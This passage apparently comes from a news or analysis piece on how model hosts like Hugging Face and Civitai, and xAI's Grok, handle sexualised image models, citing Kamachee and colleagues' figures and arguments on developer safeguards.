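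Hosts that cite their size as a reason not to check every model could still ban the most prolific uploaders and test the most popular tools, which would take a small fraction of the work. Hugging Face stores more than 2.9 million models, but uploads are far from evenly spread among users. On Civitai, 2,804 people had uploaded all of the "Celebrity" variants, and one of them had uploaded 975.

xAI can change its closed model, Grok, for every user at once, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. But keeping a model on the company's servers doesn't help if the company tolerates misuse, and some defenders of open models argue that closed ones can be just as bad. In the peak hour, Grok users made 7,751 sexualised images, according to an analysis that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

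Kamachee and colleagues argue that each developer's choice matters even while others publish unprotected models, because early releases shape what later developers and users build on. Their figures support both this argument and the objection that one developer's restraint is pointless. Wan 2.x alone accounted for 62% of the search results for sexual models on Civitai and an archive of its content. A single poorly protected family can therefore supply most of the demand, but better safeguards at that one company before release could also have made a large difference.
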